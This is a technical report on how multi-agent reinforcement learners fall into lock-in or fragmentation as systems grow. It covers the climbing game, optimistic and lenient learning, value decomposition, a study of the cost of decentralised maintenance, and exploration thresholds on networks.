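# Rigid Lock-in and Fragmentation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as Systems Grow

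## Learning agents, coordination and the two ways it fails

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, or programs that choose actions, learn at the same time by trial and error in a shared environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes agents that steer a hundred robots around a warehouse, drive cars through a busy junction, or trade on an electronic market. In all of these settings, the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, and there is often no central controller to coordinate them.

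Coordination among such agents can fail in two opposite ways. In lock-in (or "pathological stability"), the agents settle on a joint behaviour so firmly that they keep to it even when a better one is available. In fragmentation, individual agents or groups of agents end up with incompatible behaviours. This report covers how each failure depends on the size of the system.

### From one learner to many

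In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly observes the state of the environment (the positions of robots and items, say), chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight.

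Many methods reach a policy by way of Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's running estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and what the latest step suggests. The agent must also explore by sometimes trying actions it currently rates lower, because otherwise it would never discover that it had rated one wrongly. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement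 Learning* that Q-learning provably converges for a single agent that observes the full state, if it explores properly and lowers its learning rate over time.

A Markov game (also called a stochastic game) extends this loop to several agents. At each step every agent chooses an action, and these choices together form the joint action. The joint action and the current state determine how likely each next state is and what reward each agent receives. The rewards may be identical for all agents, directly opposed, or anything in between. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. In level-based foraging, a small test world in which robots collect items on a grid, each robot has six actions, so three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776.

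One response is to let a single central learner choose the whole joint action. This removes the coordination problem, but the learner has to explore every combination of actions and needs a channel to every agent. The opposite response is to use independent learners, which each update their own policy from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two in a foraging task with two robots. Both versions of Q-learning eventually found the best joint policy, but the independent learners, which each had 6 actions to try in every state compared with the central learner's 36, found it sooner. Amato describes a compromise, centralised training, as the most common approach. The training process uses information about all agents, and afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

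Independent learners are simple, but each agent's learning problem changes as the others learn, which is called non-stationarity. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024) formalize this in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*: the Q-value of one agent's action is an average over the other agents' actions, whose probabilities change as those agents learn. Old experience therefore loses its relevance, and agents may keep adjusting to one another without ever settling. The single-agent convergence guarantee no longer applies. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known convergence proofs for several learners cover only restricted kinds of game, and mostly only specific algorithms.

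### A population with two conventions

A small example can show both failures. Suppose N agents meet repeatedly in pairs. In every meeting, each agent chooses A or B, and both earn 10 if their choices match and nothing if they differ. There is one state and no future to plan for, so each agent needs only two Q-values, one for A and one for B.

Let x be the share of A among the choices that an agent encounters. Choosing A then earns the agent 10x on average, and choosing B earns it 10(1 − x), so A is the better choice whenever x is above one half. But x changes because the other agents are learning too. If 55% of early choices happen to be A, then choosing A earns 5.5 on average and choosing B earns 4.5. The agents shift towards A, which raises x and widens the gap, and this can continue until the whole population chooses A. If x starts at 45%, the same process can lead everyone to B. Each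 of these outcomes is a convention, which is one of several workable joint behaviours and benefits each agent because the others follow it too.

Game theory describes such end points as Nash equilibria. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. With two agents, the example has three: both choose A, both choose B, or both toss a fair coin. Each agent receives 10 in the matching equilibria and 5 on average in the coin-toss equilibrium. Learning is not equally likely to reach all three. In the stability analysis of such coordination games in *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (2013), every configuration with randomising agents is unstable as long as the agents do not explore, so each agent ends up settling on a single action.

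**Lock-in** means that agents keep to a joint behaviour although a better one exists or conditions have changed, and ordinary learning does not move them off it. Suppose that everyone has settled on A, and that a match on B now pays 12 instead of 10. Everyone would gain if the whole population moved, but an agent that moves alone finds no partner and earns nothing. Exploration helps less than one might expect. If every agent still tries B in one meeting out of twenty, choosing A earns 9.5 on average and choosing B earns 0.6. Each agent's Q-values are accurate, and they favour staying. For an individual learner to find B the better choice, a match on B would have to pay more than 190, nineteen times as much as a match on A. (As long as the two conventions pay the same, a population that never leaves A is not locked in, however firmly it holds, because it is missing nothing.)

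**Fragmentation** means that agents or groups of agents have incompatible behaviours, so the population as a whole is not coordinated. Suppose 50 of 100 agents choose A and the other 50 choose B. How much reward this loses depends on who meets whom. If partners are random, about half of all meetings fail and the average reward is about 5. This split is also unlikely to last, since any chance majority will grow. But if agents have nine out of ten meetings within their own camp, each earns 9 on average and would earn 1 after switching. No agent gains by switching, so the split is a Nash equilibrium. The average reward of 9 out of 10 looks respectable, although every meeting between the camps fails. This population is both fragmented and locked in, so the two failures can occur together even though they are opposites in how much agreement they involve.

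Healthy stability is desirable, meaning coordination that survives noise but changes when a better joint behaviour becomes available. The arithmetic above suggests why it is hard to achieve. The feedback that keeps agents choosing A when a few choose B by mistake also keeps them choosing A when a few try an improved B. An independent learner has only its own rewards to learn from, so it cannot easily tell these situations apart.

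### Older names for the same failures

"Pathological stability" and "fragmentation" are descriptive labels, not an established pair of technical terms. Several literatures have studied these problems under other names, which do not correspond exactly.

Equilibrium selection is the problem of how agents arrive at one equilibrium when a game has several. In the Stag Hunt, the standard example, two hunters who both go after a stag earn 4 each, and two who both go after hares earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but hares are the safer choice against an unpredictable partner, so independent learners can drift towards them early in training, when everyone is still acting more or less at random. This drift is closely related to relative overgeneralization. "Lock-in", a term from the economics of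 technology, concerns why agents stay at a poor outcome after they reach it.

For fragmentation, the common term for a plain mismatch is miscoordination. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe its source as the Pareto-selection problem. If "both go left" and "both go right" are equally good plans, agents that choose separately may end up with one going left and the other right. Researchers who study how conventions emerge use "subconvention" for a local convention that a cluster of agents maintains against the rest of the population. "Fragmentation" itself is an established term in work on markets. *Market fragmentation and market consolidation* (2019) models adaptive traders who learn where to trade, and finds that they can split between markets without the model imposing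 any differences between them, even when the markets have identical properties.

### Three questions behind the word "stable"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "stable", which can refer to whether the policies have stopped changing, whether the joint behaviour is good, or whether that behaviour would change if a better one appeared.

Whether policies have stopped changing is a question about convergence, which has stricter and looser definitions. In the strict definition that Albrecht and colleagues use, the joint policy approaches a solution such as a Nash equilibrium. In looser definitions, only the average behaviour or the average reward does. In practice, researchers mostly watch the reward curve until it flattens, but their textbook warns that a flat curve may not establish any of these kinds of convergence. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent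 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) derives a stability index from the variance of the temporal-difference errors, which also tracks how unsettled the learning is. The study sensibly plots this index and the rate of successful cooperation on separate axes.

A separate axis is necessary because agents can settle into bad behaviour or do well without settling. The hare hunters are in equilibrium, but both earn less than they could. Their outcome is not Pareto-optimal, since another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both lose when both defect, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised form of independent Q-learning in 2010, and Albrecht and colleagues report that in this game the learners can behave chaotically,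 never converge, and still earn more on average than they would at equilibrium.

Neither of the other answers establishes whether agents would leave a joint behaviour for a better one. *Self-organization in a distributed coordination game through heuristic rules* (2016) studies agents with simple learning rules that must coordinate on a set of possibly identical choices. Such coordination may take time to reach but can be "quite stable" afterwards. This stability is useful when the choices are identical, because there is nothing better to move to. It would count as lock-in if it continued after one of the choices improved, and the only way to find out whether it would is to improve one and watch what the agents do.

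### What grows when a system grows

"Scale" is at least as ambiguous as "stable". It can refer to five quantities, each of which affects the two-convention population differently.

| Quantity | Meaning | Effect in the two-convention example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents (N) | How many learners the population contains | More agents have to move before a new convention prevails |
| Density | Agents per unit of space | Agents run into one another more often |
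| Degree | How many others an agent directly interacts with | Each agent's experience covers more of the population |
| Number of actions | How many conventions are on offer | With k conventions, random choices match only once in k meetings |
| Length of training | How many updates each agent makes | Early differences have more time to disappear or to harden |

These quantities are easy to mix up because they often change together. On a square grid with sides of length L, the number of agents is the density times L², so doubling the sides at a constant density quadruples the population. Yamaguchi varies grid size and density separately, perhaps partly for this reason. The coordination game in *Self-organization in a distributed coordination game through heuristic rules* has N agents and N choices, so adding agents also adds choices. But the number of agents can also change without affecting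 the number of joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables divided among n agents, where the number of joint actions is the same for any n.

The difference between the number of agents (N) and their degree (the number of neighbours each has) is clearest on networks. Every agent in a ring has two neighbours, however long the ring, while every agent in a fully connected network has N − 1. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) derives an amount of exploration that is sufficient for learning to converge. This amount rises with the number of agents in a fully connected network but not in a ring. An experiment that adds agents to a fully connected population therefore changes both N and degree, and cannot show which of them mattered. A higher degree does not always make learning harder. *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning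 for networked coordination games* (2023) identifies a regime in which better-connected agents can be less rational, meaning that they can choose more noisily, and still learn to play an equilibrium.

Results on "larger systems" therefore cannot simply be pooled. A finding about density is not evidence about degree, and a population that looks fragmented after a short run may still be converging.

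Coordination can also deteriorate when none of the five quantities changes. Bhustali and colleagues had four agents inspect and repair the four components of a deteriorating system, and computed near-optimal central plans for comparison. On average, the decentralised algorithms fell short of the optimum by 0.3% when the system needed all four components to work, and by 10.3% when it needed only one. The number of agents stayed the same, but the added redundancy plausibly left more room for them to disagree about which of them should do the repairs.

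## Why independent learners settle for an inferior joint action

The early drift towards hares in the Stag Hunt is a simple case of relative overgeneralization. Each agent judges an action by its average result across the other agents' actions, so its part of an inferior joint action can look better than its part of the best one. These averages can be accurate, so collecting more experience of the same kind does not help. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the idea to cooperative coevolution, a form of evolutionary search in which separate populations each evolve one part of a solution.

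### The climbing game

The standard example comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Agents A and B each have three actions, and both receive the reward in the cell they jointly select. The margins show the average reward for each action when the partner picks each of its own actions equally often.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
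|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **A's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), which gives a reward of 11. But a0 gives −30 whenever B picks b1, so if B picks uniformly at random, the expected reward of a0 is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. The safe action a2 has an expected reward of (0 + 6 + 5)/3, or about 3.7. B likewise ranks its third action above its first, so both agents start to favour the third. As B picks b0 less often, a0 succeeds less often, which makes the problem worse.

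The agents move away from the safe pair. Once A mostly plays a2, B learns that b1 yields 6 and b2 only 5, so it switches to b1. A then learns that a1 yields 7 and a2 only 6, so it switches to a1. The learners that Claus and Boutilier ran for 2,500 rounds followed this path and stopped at (a1, b1), which yields 7. To reach (a0, b0), which yields 11, both agents must switch at once, because if only one does, both receive −30. If B otherwise keeps to b1, a0 becomes A's best action only when B plays b0 in more than 77% of rounds. The corresponding threshold for B is 73%, and occasional exploration falls far short of both.

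Claus and Boutilier also give a theorem for such games. If exploration declines over time in a suitable way, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches one. The theorem does not specify which equilibrium they reach, and as exploration declines, the agents become less likely to switch together to a better one. Relative overgeneralization thus leads to lock-in, because it steers the agents to the inferior outcome and they then stop exploring.

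Claus and Boutilier found that independent learners performed much like joint-action learners, which observe the partner's actions and estimate a value for every combination of actions. A joint-action learner can therefore learn that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11. But it chooses its action by weighting those values by the partner's past behaviour, which gives nearly the same averages that an independent learner estimates directly.

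### How this differs from miscoordination

The averages are misleading in the climbing game, but they are tied in the two-convention game, where the only risk is miscoordination and a small chance difference is enough to break the tie. When Claus and Boutilier ran the two-convention game 100 times, independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each convention in about half of the trials.

Their penalty game contains both problems. The agents each receive 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty k. All other combinations give a reward of 0. The first and third actions each have an expected reward of (10 + k)/3 against a random partner, and the second has an expected reward of 2/3, so the inferior second action looks best when k is below −8. In the experiments,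 larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach a 10, and at k = −100 they were almost certain to settle for the 2.

Fixing one problem can cause the other. Claus and Boutilier tested an optimistic rule under which joint-action learners valued each action by the best reward it could bring. The rule did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because the first and third actions looked equally good and the rule ignored which one the partner was using. When the rule also weighted each action by the chance that the partner would match it, the agents reached a reward of 10 every time.

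Wei and Luke point out that relative overgeneralization needs at least three actions per agent, which may explain why research on small test problems overlooked it for so long. This holds for two agents that always share one reward. With only two actions each, the payoffs for the two mismatches shift the agents' averages in opposite directions, so at least one agent favours its part of the better outcome. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters earn different amounts in a mismatch, and two actions are enough to produce the same effect.

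### A threshold that rises with the number of agents

A risky action is worth choosing only if the partner is likely enough to choose it too. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a game in which two agents receive a reward of 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. A has the higher expected reward only if the partner chooses it with a probability above 2/5. Agents that start by choosing uniformly among three actions choose A with probability 1/3, so A is initially the worse choice for both.

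The calculation that follows extends this reasoning to N agents. It is an original illustration and not a published result. Suppose that a risky action pays an agent 11 if all N agents choose it and costs it 30 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 5. Let q be the chance that all the others choose the risky action. It is then the better choice if

11q − 30(1 − q) > 5, which means q > 35/41 ≈ 0.854.

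If the others act independently and each chooses the risky action with probability p, then q = p^(N−1), so p must exceed (35/41)^(1/(N−1)).

Exploration limits how high p can be. If an agent picks at random between the two actions 5% of the time and otherwise always chooses the risky one, it chooses the risky one with probability 0.975.

| Number of agents (N) | Probability needed from each other agent | Most random exploration that still permits it | Average value of the risky action at 5% exploration |
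|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.854 | 29% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.3% | −26.7 |

At 5% exploration, the good outcome persists with up to seven agents but not with eight. With ten, each agent would correctly learn that the safe action is better, even if all the others chose the risky one whenever they weren't exploring.

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) call this effect the alter-exploration problem in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5%, that chance is about 10% with two agents, 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

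Less exploration would protect the good outcome once the agents reach it, but it would not help them find it. If ten agents start by choosing at random, an agent that tries the risky action sees it succeed, on average, once in 512 attempts. With a hundred agents, it would almost never succeed.

The example is deliberately harsh, since a single defector ruins the outcome for everyone who took the risk. A task that tolerates a few defectors has a lower threshold. The relevant number may also be the degree and not N. If an agent's reward depends only on its direct neighbours, the exponent is the number of neighbours, and each agent in a ring of any length faces the same threshold as in a group of three. (Research on learning dynamics derives exploration thresholds for networks more generally.)

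### Optimism and what it costs

Most remedies for independent learners make them optimistic. An agent can judge an action by its best past result rather than its average, assuming that the bad results came from partners who were still exploring. This works in the climbing game, where the best results of A's three actions are 11, 7 and 6, so A chooses a0, and B chooses b0 for the same reason. Distributed Q-learning (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) follows this principle by raising a Q-value when a better result arrives and never lowering it.

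Random rewards can mislead this approach. Palmer and colleagues describe a variant of the climbing game in which (a1, b1) gives a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a learner that remembers only the best result sees 14, prefers it to 11, and settles on the wrong pair. An independent learner should ignore bad results caused by a partner's mistakes but not those caused by the environment, and it cannot tell the two apart.

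**Hysteretic Q-learning** is a compromise with two learning rates. The agent updates its estimate at the larger rate α when a new result exceeds it, and at the smaller rate β when the result falls short. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the defaults in Wei and Luke's comparison, A's estimates against a random partner settle on average near 6.7 for a0 and 5.4 for a2, so the tenfold difference in rates is enough to reverse their ranking. For the climbing game, Wei and Luke tuned β down to 0.0001, which nearly stops estimates from falling.

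Each agent needs more optimism as the number of agents grows. In the risky-or-safe game above, two agents that start at random need α to be about six times β for the risky action to look better. Ten agents need a ratio of about 3,000, because successes are much rarer. Chance misleads a learner this optimistic almost as easily as one that remembers only the best result. Hysteretic learning may therefore have no good setting when a large group has to coordinate in a noisy environment.

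**Lenient learning** reduces the agent's optimism over time. Each action has a temperature that falls slightly each time the agent uses it. At high temperatures, the agent ignores most results that are lower than expected. It counts more of them as the temperature falls, until it learns from the plain average. With Wei and Luke's default settings, a lower-than-expected result has a 2% chance of counting at the start and about a 95% chance after the agent has tried the action a thousand times. This gives partners time to learn before their mistakes lower the agent's estimate of an action. However, the schedule has to suit the problem. If leniency ends before the partners have settled, relative overgeneralization returns, and if it lasts too long, the agent overvalues actions because of lucky results.

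Wei and Luke tested lenient learning and six other algorithms on twelve games. The algorithms are now old, but the results illustrate the trade-off well. In the plain climbing game, distributed Q-learning ranked first and hysteretic Q-learning second. With random payoffs in one cell of the table, distributed Q-learning fell to fifth. With random payoffs in every cell, lenient learning ranked first, but no algorithm solved the game completely. Ordinary Q-learning ranked sixth of seven in all three versions. Some differences between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

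**Negative update intervals** extend a similar idea to neural-network agents and multi-step tasks. Palmer and colleagues embedded the climbing game in a grid world where two firefighters must put out a fire together, and each makes one irrevocable choice that determines the outcome. Hysteretic and lenient learners did fairly well in a layout where the firefighters could see each other choose, but settled on inferior joint policies in one where they could not. For each choice, the new algorithm estimates the range of total rewards from episodes in which the agents do not miscoordinate, and discards episodes outside this range. It consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts, with and without random rewards. However, it has to sort whole episodes by the choice they amount to, which is easy when there is one irrevocable decision but much harder when there is not.

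**MaxMax Q-learning** puts the optimism into a model of what might happen next. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, each agent learns the range of states that could follow its action, depending on what its partners do. It samples M states s′ from this range and moves its Q-value towards the best of them:

max over s′ of [ R(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The outer maximum assumes that the partners will cooperate, and the inner one that the agent will act well afterwards. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method often matched or beat existing alternatives. They developed it for deterministic environments, where differences between next states can only come from the partners. In a noisy environment, the outer maximum would presumably also assume good luck. Each agent must also learn the additional models and keep its range of states wide enough to include the ideal one but narrow enough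 to search.

**Risk-seeking objectives** give the older rules a firmer mathematical basis. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average of an action's possible values Q with

(1/β) log E[ exp(βQ) ]

where β now measures optimism and is not a learning rate. As β approaches zero this expression becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. In the climbing game with a random partner, the first action overtakes the others for both agents once β exceeds about 0.13.

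Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, each with two agents. On a small grid where near misses of the best position carried a penalty of 10, ordinary learners gathered at a safe but inferior position, while optimistic learners found the best one. In a task where two agents keep a ball centred on a table, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. These gaps are too small to establish much, given ten runs per method and standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.1. The decentralised version also requires deterministic transitions, so it does not solve the problem of chance either.

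### Value decomposition

Centralised training is another way to avoid this problem, because agents can use the full table of joint rewards during training. Value decomposition learns a single estimate of the joint value, built from separate values for each agent, so that after training each agent can choose the action that is best by its own values. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the joint value is the sum of the agents' individual values. QMIX, a more flexible method, combines them with a learned function that must be monotonic, meaning that raising any agent's individual value can never lower the joint value.

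These restrictions make decentralised choices possible, but they also rule out many reward tables. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a case with two failed components, each with its own agent that either repairs it or does nothing. In a series system both components have to work, so both agents should repair. In a parallel system one working component is enough, so only the cheaper one needs repair. When VDN fits its sum to the rewards in either system, agent 1's value for repairing exceeds its value for doing nothing by c_f/2 − c₁, where c_f is the cost of a system failure and c₁ the cost of agent 1's repair. If the repairs cost 50 and 30 and a failure costs 240, the differences for the two agents are 70 and 90, so both repair in either system. This is right for the series system, but in the parallel system they spend 80 when repairing only the cheaper component would cost 30.

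QMIX has a related limit because it combines the agents' values with a monotonic function, which cannot represent a preference that reverses with the partner's action. In the parallel system, repairing is good if the partner does nothing and wasteful if the partner repairs. Bhustali and colleagues conclude that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action, but their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that it cannot represent the rewards exactly. QMIX could still choose the best joint action, despite inaccurate values, if it ranked repair higher for one agent and doing nothing higher for the other.

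Something similar happened when VDN and QMIX were trained on the climbing game. The best VDN run estimated the value of the best joint action at about −9, although its true value is 11, and settled on a joint action worth 6. The learners of 1998 also reached that joint action, but they then moved on to another. QMIX also got the values wrong, although a few of its runs ended on the best joint action by coincidence.

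### The price of decentralisation

The same study by Bhustali and colleagues provides the most direct recent measurement of how much separate decision-making reduces performance. It covers nine algorithms that differ in how centralized they are. Most are actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are.

The best possible return in the climbing game is 275 over an episode of 25 steps. The two algorithms that choose the whole joint action centrally, DDQN and JAC, reached it consistently over 30 training runs. DCMAC, which gives every agent the full information but lets each choose its action separately, always ended at 175, a reward of 7 per step. IACC, whose agents share a central critic during training but act on their own information, usually did the same. MAPPO, another method with a central critic, also failed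 to reach the optimum. Modern neural networks thus often settle on the same joint action as the simple learners of 1998, unless a single learner chooses for all the agents.

The main experiments use the four-agent maintenance task. Each component can be intact, badly damaged or failed, and its agent has imperfect information about the damage. At each step the agent can do nothing, inspect or repair, so there are 81 joint actions. The system works as long as at least k of its four components work, so k = 4 is a series system and k = 1 is a fully redundant, parallel system. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections cost between 3 and 8, and a failure of the whole system costs three times the sum of all repair costs.

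The central plans come from SARSOP, a planning algorithm that knows how the components deteriorate. Bhustali and colleagues trained each learning algorithm ten times. The table gives the extra cost of the best run relative to the central plan, in per cent, calculated from the reported costs. ("PS" means that the agents share one network, which receives the agent's number as an input.)

| Algorithm | What is central | k = 4 (series) | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 (parallel) |
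|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | Training, information and choice | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| JAC | Training, information and choice | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| DCMAC | Training and information | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| IACC-PS | Training | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| MAPPO-PS | Training | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| QMIX-PS | Training | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| VDN-PS | Training | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
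| IPPO-PS | Nothing | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| IAC-PS | Nothing | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |

The study's overall averages, 0.3% and 10.3%, cover only the lower seven rows. At k = 3 the two fully central learners did no better than the others, so the gap there probably reflects ordinary learning error rather than decentralisation. In the parallel system, central choice brings the extra cost down to about 1%, while a central critic alone leaves it at 6% or more. IACC-PS did much better than IAC-PS, its counterpart without a central critic, but MAPPO-PS was only slightly ahead of IPPO-PS. Centralised training therefore narrows the gap in some cases but does not close it.

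The agents' policies in the parallel system show why they cost more than the near-optimal plan. That plan maintains components 1 and 2, which are the cheapest to repair, and lets the other two fail. The best DCMAC run maintained only component 2. The best IACC-PS run maintained both but repaired each on a fixed five-step cycle without inspecting either. JAC, which chooses actions centrally, also fell short in four of its ten runs, which ended up costing about 7% more than the central plan. The worst of these also maintained only component 2.

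The table seems to understate the problem. It shows the best of ten runs, and the typical run was worse. Two of the ten IAC-PS runs in the parallel system cost more than four times as much as the central plan. SARSOP also ran out of time before proving its plans optimal. Its plan for the parallel system cost 50, and it proved only that no plan can cost less than about 44, so the true gap from the optimum may be larger. Still, the best run of every algorithm easily beat the best simple maintenance rule, which cost 39% more than the central plan.

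How much of this loss comes from relative overgeneralization is uncertain. When Bhustali and colleagues split the extra cost into repairs, inspections, call-outs and failure risk, no single item explained it across algorithms. Disagreement over who should do the repairs is closer to miscoordination than to relative overgeneralization. The climbing game isolates relative overgeneralization much better, but it has only two agents.

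The study also cannot show how the loss grows with N, because SARSOP could compute a reference plan for at most four components. The pattern across levels of redundancy was the same with two and three components and with a lower cost of failure. Earlier benchmarks went up to 100 components but compared the learners only with simple rules, so they could not measure the distance to the optimum. The threshold calculation above gives a reason to expect larger losses in larger groups when success depends on everyone, but Bhustali and colleagues leave the size of the loss in large systems an open question.

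## How exploration and the number of connections decide which outcomes are stable

Exploration causes mistakes that make risky joint actions look worse, but it also affects how many outcomes a group of learners can settle into. With little exploration, the same agents may settle into any of several joint behaviours, or never settle at all, while with enough exploration they always reach the same one, wherever they start. The amount needed depends mainly on how strongly agents affect one another's rewards and on how many others each agent interacts with. The total number of agents often matters only because it changes these two factors.

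### Q-learning as a continuous process

The mathematics is simplest when agents repeat a one-step game, as in the two-convention example. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, study agents that update their Q-values by

Q_i ← (1 − α) Q_i + α r_i

where r_i is the expected reward of action i against the other agents' current policies. The agent then chooses action i with the softmax probability

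x_i = exp(Q_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Q_j / T)

The temperature T is the exploration rate. If A's Q-value exceeds B's by 1, the agent chooses A almost always at T = 0.1, 73% of the time at T = 1, and 52% of the time at T = 10.

When the learning rate α is small, the policy changes almost smoothly, and its path follows the Q-learning dynamics:

(dx_i/dt) / x_i = r_i − r̄ + T Σ_j x_j ln(x_j / x_i)

Here r̄ is the agent's average reward under its current policy. The difference r_i − r̄ makes actions that earn more than average more frequent. The term multiplied by T is positive for rare actions and negative for common ones, so it pulls the policy back towards an even mix.

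The two forces balance at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), where every agent's policy satisfies

x_i = exp(r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(r_j / T)

At a QRE, agents choose actions with higher payoffs more often, but every action has a nonzero probability. As T approaches zero, the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. As T grows without limit, every agent's choices approach a uniform distribution over its actions, regardless of their payoffs.

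These dynamics make learning easier than it would be in practice. At each step an agent updates every action using the exact expected reward, whereas a real independent learner receives only one noisy reward, for the action it took. The Q-learning simulations described below make the same simplification.

### A guarantee that depends on connections

Hussain and colleagues consider agents on a network. Each agent plays a two-player game with every neighbour, uses the same action in all of these games, and adds up the rewards. They prove that the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique QRE from any starting point if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

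T > ½ × σ × (maximum degree)

The intensity of identical interests, σ, is calculated by adding the payoff tables of each pair of connected agents, aligned so that matching cells refer to the same joint action. The spectral norm of each sum is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and σ is the largest of these norms across all connected pairs. If one agent's gain is always the other's equal loss in every pair, the tables cancel and σ is zero, so any positive exploration rate is enough. If both agents always receive the same reward, adding their tables doubles each entry.

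Two related conditions are useful in other cases. The first replaces ½σ with the largest change in any action's reward that a single neighbour can cause by switching actions. It also uses each agent's own degree instead of the maximum, so an agent with few connections can explore less than one with many. The second applies when every connected pair plays the same game. It replaces the maximum degree with the spectral norm of the network's adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 elsewhere). This norm never exceeds the maximum degree and can be much smaller.

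The number of agents appears in none of these conditions. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* explains, for an earlier version of the result, that the proof treats exploration as a bonus each agent receives for mixing its actions. The bonus pulls each agent towards a mixed policy, while its neighbours' influence can pull it away. If the bonus outweighs the combined influence of all neighbours, only one resting point can exist. Agents elsewhere in the network are not part of this comparison.

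The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also converge at lower exploration rates. To see how the true boundary moves, Hussain and colleagues simulated two three-action games known to produce cycles and chaos. For each network, they looked for the lowest exploration rate at which learning converged from all ten starting points. As they added agents, this rate stayed constant in a ring but rose linearly in a fully connected network. In a star, where one hub connects to every other agent, it rose more slowly than in the fully connected network.

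### Two conventions on a network

The two-convention game shows what the guarantee means for coordination. Suppose that each agent has d neighbours and earns 1 for every neighbour who makes the same choice. (The calculations in this example and in the next part apply the published equations to new cases and are not themselves published results.)

If everyone chooses A with probability x, choosing A earns dx and choosing B earns d(1 − x). A QRE in which all agents behave alike must therefore satisfy

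ln[ x / (1 − x) ] = d(2x − 1) / T

An even mix, x = ½, always solves this equation. To see whether it is stable, suppose x rises slightly to ½ + h. The reward gap between A and B becomes 2dh. For small gaps, the softmax rule raises the probability of A by the gap divided by 4T, so each agent's new deviation is dh/(2T). When T is below d/2, this deviation is larger than h, and the population moves away from the even mix.

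Each agent's payoff table has a 1 for each match and a 0 for each mismatch, so σ = 2 and the theorem's guarantee begins at T = d. This is twice the true boundary in this game, d/2, above which the even mix is the only resting point. The two differ because the proof uses T as a lower bound on how strongly exploration pulls an agent back, while with two actions this strength is always at least 2T.

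| Network of 100 agents | Maximum degree | Even mix unstable below | Guarantee from maximum degree | Guarantee from spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2 |
| Star | 99 | T = 5.0 | T = 99 | T = 9.9 |
| Fully connected | 99 | T = 49.5 | T = 99 | T = 99 |

The unique outcome above the threshold is no coordination at all, with every agent tossing a coin. Below the threshold, a population whose members start alike moves to one of two conventions, and the starting point decides which. On a ring at T = 0.9, agents choose the prevailing action 76% of the time, and at T = 0.5 they choose it 98% of the time. (Some networks can also hold both conventions at once in separate communities, which a later section covers.)

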